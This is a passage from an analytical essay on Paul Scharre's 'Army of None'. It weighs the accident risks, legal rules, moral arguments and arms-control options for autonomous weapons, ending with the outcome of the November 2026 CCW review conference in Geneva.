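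Lewis's description of the F/A-18 shootdown differs from the one above. He writes that the Patriot mistook the plane for a ballistic missile and that the operator approved the attack. Hawley and Scharre say that the missile track was false and that the battery fired automatically. Hawley investigated the accidents for the Army, so his version is probably more reliable.

### From false alarms to a flash war

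An accident could do far more damage if it started a war or made one worse. Scharre opens *Army of None* with a false alarm that could have started one. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was responsible for reporting the launch to his superiors. He thought a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and when he called the operators of the ground-based radars, they had detected nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 but reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

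This is true, but programmers could have programmed it to wait for confirmation from ground radar, which Petrov also checked. It would have been harder to program in his judgment that an attack with five missiles made no strategic sense. Petrov also did not control any missiles himself, and Scharre acknowledges in his earlier paper that nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have reacted to a different report. He is also only one example, and the Patriot crews did not doubt their computers even though they could have.

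Petrov had a few minutes to think, and Scharre worries that future machines will leave people no time at all. He compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American share prices fell nearly 10% in minutes. Official investigators found that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted by driving prices down further. Other researchers disputed this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was partly responsible for the crash. According to most analyses, automated trading at least made the crash worse.

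Scharre uses "flash war" to mean fighting that starts or escalates because machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. The comparison with markets is good in some respects. Rival armed forces, like rival traders, keep their software secret, so nobody can test how the two sides' systems will behave together. Both also have strong reasons to be faster than their competitors. The dispute about what caused the crash doesn't weaken the analogy much, because an enemy could manipulate a predictable weapon just as a trader could manipulate a predictable program.

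The book's other financial example is a good parallel for a weapon that nobody can stop, though it did not depend on rival programs provoking each other. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the $365 million in assets the firm had at the start of the day, according to a discussion of the book by AI and Faith.

An accident would be more dangerous in war than in the stock market, because share prices can recover from a crash but nobody can undo a missile strike. Regulators also use "circuit breakers" to suspend trading when a price moves too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these stopped trading more than 1,000 times. Battlefields have no such fail-safe, Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). Governments can call each other, but they may not believe what they hear. The Soviet Union had a hotline to Washington in 1983, but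 an American denial of an attack would have meant little, because the United States would also have denied a real one.

The analogy is weakest on speed. Trading programs can exchange orders in milliseconds, but ships, aircraft and ground robots have to move through the physical world. Scharre named one of the book's six parts "Flash War", but when asked at the Carnegie Council in 2018, he conceded that physical flash wars were "probably not that plausible". He could imagine a Chinese robot trying to seize an American underwater drone and the two shooting at each other, but he expected this to happen slowly enough for people to begin to react.

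A slower kind of escalation seems more likely. Launching a Harpy is a decision to attack, because it will not come back. A reusable drone, however, can patrol a tense border before any fighting begins. As Scharre pointed out in his 2016 paper, a fully autonomous one could in effect start hostilities without a human decision to attack. Political leaders might then escalate the conflict at human speed, perhaps without knowing that the first shot was a mistake.

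Scharre told his Carnegie audience that he was more worried about cyberspace, where attacks and responses really can take milliseconds and the pressure to automate is greater. He described Mayhem, a program that won a DARPA competition in which machines found and repaired weaknesses in their own networks while attacking those of their rivals. Scharre ranked it among the top 20 hackers in the world, and AI systems have become much better at hacking since. A runaway exchange between such programs could do serious harm outside computer networks, because gas pumps and cities' food supplies depend on the internet. Leaders would still have to decide whether to respond with military force, but they might have to do so before anyone understood what the programs had done.

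## Law, moral judgment and the case for a ban

Scharre argues in *Army of None* that the laws of war govern the effects of an attack and do not expressly require a person to choose the targets. If he is right, an autonomous weapon can be lawful as long as its users follow the rules that apply to any other weapon.

Three of those rules cause most of the difficulty. Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones and may not deliberately attack civilians. Under proportionality, the civilian harm they expect must not outweigh the military value of the target. They also may not attack people who have surrendered or are too badly injured to fight.

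How hard these rules are for a machine to follow depends largely on where it operates. Scharre told a Carnegie Council audience that a large metal object under the sea is a military submarine, not a hospital or a school. The submarine might be friendly, so there is a risk of fratricide, but not of harming civilians. A crowded city is much harder, because fighters often wear civilian clothes and their behavior may be the only sign that they are fighters. In a year in Iraq, Scharre never had anyone in his sights whom he could confidently call an insurgent. In one gun battle in Diyala province, the people shooting toward his truck were probably allied Iraqi police, some of them out of uniform, and a machine programmed simply to return fire would have attacked them.

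Proportionality is a matter of judgment, and lawyers have no formula for it. Scharre thought a machine would need human-level moral reasoning to weigh civilian lives against a target's value. But a commander could make that judgment in advance by setting a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target, and the weapon would only need to count the civilians nearby. A commander could also decide that some targets, such as mobile launchers with nuclear missiles, are so important that destroying them would outweigh the likely harm even if the weapon could not sense its surroundings.

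Surrender is harder to plan for. Software can recognize a white flag, but Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban, points out that surrendering is a matter of intention. Soldiers could raise their arms to stop a weapon and then keep advancing, so a weapon that accepted every surrender would soon be useless. But a weapon that ignored all surrenders would be illegal. John Canning, a retired US Navy weapons designer, suggested building weapons that aim at a soldier's rifle instead of the soldier, so that people could save themselves by moving away from the rifle.

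Human Rights Watch (2016), a leading member of the campaign for a ban, argued that telling fighters from civilians depends on cues such as tone of voice and body language, and that nobody can credibly assume machines will learn to read them. This is a strong objection to using autonomous weapons against people in a city, but a weak one to using them against submarines.

People keep their legal duties in either setting. In a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre said an autonomous weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is". Someone must therefore decide that each attack is lawful. In Scharre's reading, the law does not require that person to pick each target or approve every shot, because one attack can include many targets, but it does require them to know enough to approve the attack. An attack also has limits in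 time and place, and a commander who leaves a weapon running for months cannot know that conditions will stay the same.

### The girl on the mountain

Scharre's main moral example comes from the spring of 2004, when his sniper team was watching the Afghan border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six came out of a village with two goats and walked a long loop around the team, looking at them. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. When the soldiers later discussed what they should have done, nobody even raised the idea of shooting her. His argument has four premises:

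1. The girl was scouting for the Taliban.
2. Anyone who does that is a lawful target, whatever their age.
3. Shooting her would still have been wrong.
4. A machine programmed only to follow the law would have shot her.

If all four are true, a machine can obey the law and still do something terrible.

The second premise is mostly consistent with the 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Scharre calls the girl a combatant, but she was more precisely a civilian taking part in hostilities, and such civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take part. Under the guidance, passing on tactical information for an attack can count as taking part, and even children too young for lawful recruitment may lose their protection. Civilians who are totally unaware of their role keep it,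 and some five-year-olds might fall into that group. The guidance also recommends using no more force than necessary, so if the team could safely have caught the girl, it should not have shot her. Some military lawyers reject that recommendation, and the guidance is not binding.

Scharre's legal claim is also weaker if judged by what the soldiers knew at the time rather than what they learned later. They thought the chirping they heard was the girl whistling to her goats, and only later realized that it was a radio. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

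The fourth premise is the weakest. In the book, Scharre imagines a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants, while in the Carnegie talk he imagines one programmed to comply with the laws of war. The second machine could hold its fire, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Its programmers could also add a rule against attacking anyone who looks like a child, just as commanders already give soldiers orders stricter than the law.

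This reply deals with the girl but not with cases nobody anticipated. Scharre also describes a young goatherd who disappeared from view below his position. Scharre crept forward and found him crouching about 75 meters away with his back turned, perhaps holding a rifle. He seemed to be talking, and might have been using a radio. Then Scharre realized that the man was singing, and relaxed. A programmer who had heard the story about the girl would write a rule about children, but probably not one about singing.

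Scharre wrote in 2018 that AI could label objects but could not combine them to understand a scene. AI systems have become much better at this, so the case against them now depends more on their unreliability than on any inability to understand scenes. Some soldiers still think the limit is permanent. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that AI calculates but cannot judge, and that close ground combat depends on judgment. In his own example, from Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine gunners all indicated the same target. He approved the attack, his men fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software might have caught the contradictions, so his story better supports giving soldiers such software than trusting their judgment alone.

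### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines might commit fewer crimes than people because they do not panic, tire or want revenge. In a 2008 report for the US Army, he outlined an "ethical governor", software that would block a weapon's unlawful attacks. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports Arkin by arguing that such a machine only needs to do better than the average soldier.

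That may not be a high bar. In surveys of deployed American troops in 2006 and 2007, more than a third of junior enlisted soldiers said torture should be allowed to get important information, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. These answers reflect attitudes rather than conduct, though, and only about 5% said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily.

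Arkin's comparison of robots with frightened soldiers leaves out remote-controlled robots. As Scharre points out, these also keep their operators out of danger, so an operator can wait when a situation is unclear. It is therefore more useful to compare robots that choose their own targets with robots that need a person's approval, and surveys of soldiers on the ground are little help with that. A government that wanted to kill civilians could also leave the ethical governor out of its weapons. Arkin supports a moratorium while researchers find out what the machines can do, but he opposes a ban because it might prevent weapons that save lives.

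Even weapons that make few mistakes could lead to more killing if the people who launch them feel less responsible. Scharre draws here on the psychologist Dave Grossman, who argued that most people resist killing but find it easier at a distance or when they share the responsibility. Grossman relied on the Army historian S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15% to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy, while nearly all machine-gun crews did. The worry is plausible, but historians have long doubted Marshall's figures, so they are weak evidence for it.

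Other critics object to letting a machine decide to kill, whatever the results. The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks people have a right to have a human decide whether to kill them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a decision by algorithm is arbitrary because programmers cannot foresee every circumstance. Scharre is unconvinced that victims lose any dignity, since there is nothing dignified about dying from a machine gun or a bomb. The law professor Kenneth Anderson adds that it would be perverse to let more people die to protect their dignity. Heyns admitted he did not know what to say if the machines turned out to save lives.

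Scharre finds the argument more persuasive when it is about the people who do the killing. He thinks someone should bear the moral pain of war, partly because that pain can make people stop. But soldiers can suffer lasting trauma from what they have done, and *Conscientious Centaurs* warns that working closely with machines may expose them to new forms of it.

Responsibility is also a legal problem. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that if a weapon unexpectedly kills civilians, it would be unfair to blame the commander and pointless to punish the machine. Scharre replies that such gaps in accountability already exist. Nobody faced criminal charges after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although the US government paid $61.8 million in compensation. But he worries that commanders who expect no blame will become careless. An army could reduce this risk by holding commanders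 responsible for launching a weapon whose behavior they could not predict.

The disagreement continues. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as the latest step, after artillery and strategic bombing, in a long shift toward fighting at a greater distance from the enemy, and denies that it fundamentally changes the morality of war. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that a decade of scholarship has not closed the responsibility gap, and that officials have focused on legal compliance at the expense of ethics. The case of the girl on the mountain partly supports Schwarz, because it shows that a lawful killing can still be wrong.

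Supporters of a ban also appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision that protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific law applies. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons violate it. Scharre objects that nobody has used the clause to ban a weapon and that public opinion is hard to measure. A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found 55% of respondents against autonomous weapons and 26% in favor. Michael Horowitz got a similar result in 2016, but support rose to 60% when he told people the weapons were more effective and protected friendly troops.

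### Centaurs and human control

Scharre prefers a mix of automation and human judgment, which he calls a "centaur" after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. He separates three things a person may do in an attack: operate the weapon, act as a fail-safe if something goes wrong, and make the moral judgment.

An American aircrew performed all three roles over Serbia in April 1999. They were using a missile's camera to steer it toward a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the missile into an empty field. A machine could have done the steering, probably more accurately. Scharre would automate the steering and leave the other two roles to people, as the Army does with its C-RAM guns.

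He also cites chess, in which people working with computers once beat computers playing alone. But chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. War, unlike chess, has no fixed rules, but the comparison no longer shows that a mixed team is best.

In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke expect the roles to reverse, with an AI directing teams of people. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body. A person on such a team could remain in the loop while the machine made the important decisions.

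Centaurs also need time and a radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where AI is most fragile and people are least able to step in. The group wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. Scharre has become more emphatic too, saying on the 80,000 Hours podcast that human control over warfare is "absolutely essential".

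Few governments would disagree in principle. Many states call for "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon calls for "appropriate" human judgment, but neither phrase has an agreed working definition. Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define its phrase for the whole process of an attack instead of focusing on what the operator can do after switching the weapon on. This fits Scharre's reading of the law, because the decision to launch may be the last one a person makes in the attack.

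### Lessons from earlier bans

*Army of None* describes a mixed record for arms control. Attempts to ban submarines and airplanes in the early twentieth century failed. The ban on chemical weapons has largely succeeded, but it did not stop Saddam Hussein or Bashar al-Assad from using them. Scharre thinks a ban's chances depend on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it is and how many countries have to cooperate. He also thinks clear, simple rules work best. Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these tests because they are useful, many countries can build them, and people still disagree about how to define them.

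Landmines are the campaigners' favorite precedent. States first tried to regulate them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons by consensus. The rules required armies to mark minefields and keep mines away from populated areas, but armies often ignored them, and many states then banned antipersonnel mines in the Ottawa Treaty. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch expects limits short of a ban on autonomous weapons to fail in the same way. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, counters that bans lock in a judgment about the technology of the time, ruling out safer mines that switch themselves off, and that they bind only countries that already respect the law. Events since 2018 have helped his side, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Ottawa Treaty because of the threat from Russia.

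Scharre ends with four options. States could ban fully autonomous weapons, ban only autonomous weapons that target people, agree on "rules of the road" to reduce the risk of accidental escalation, or adopt a general principle of human judgment in war. Their effects on three of the weapons described earlier would be very different:

| Option | Would it prohibit the Harpy? | The drones in the Bakhmut test? | Phalanx in automatic mode? |
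|---|---|---|---|
| Ban fully autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban those that target people | No | Yes | No |
| Rules of the road | Probably not, but they might limit its use | Probably not, but they might limit their use | No |
| General principle | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |

A ban on targeting people looks the most promising by Scharre's tests. It would cover the uses most people find horrible, avoid the hardest problems of distinction and surrender, and let armies keep their weapons against radars and missiles. It would not prevent all civilian deaths, though, since a weapon aimed at a fuel tank can kill people nearby, as the Zaporizhzhia strike showed.

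Rules of the road would require less of governments. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested antisatellite weapons during the Cold War, but neither deployed them on a large scale, even without a treaty. However, only two countries had to show restraint in that case.

Speaking to the CCW's experts shortly before the book came out, Scharre (2017) favored starting from the human role: "The technology changes, but the human stays the same." This approach avoids Dunlap's objection about outdated bans, but a principle broad enough to last may be too vague to forbid anything.

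The campaign for a treaty has moved closer to a mixture of these options. When Scharre wrote, it wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Targeting people* (2019), by campaign member Article 36, argued for a ban on targeting people but said this alone would not be enough. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called for both "prohibitions and restrictions", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). They called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". They had first asked in 2023 for rules by 2026.

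### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's members had a chance to meet that deadline at a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a binding protocol, and a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news site Jurist reports that the figure includes states that are only open to negotiating.

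The CCW has 128 members, and under its consensus rule any of them can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, and on the opening day it blocked the agenda.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. Supporters of a treaty accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts instead of a "protocol". In the draft of about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold plainly favors a treaty, but Jurist's account of the result agrees with his.

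An expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterward whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts finally have a text to write, but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

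Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines. They could probably agree on stronger rules there, but those rules would not bind Russia or the United States unless those countries joined.
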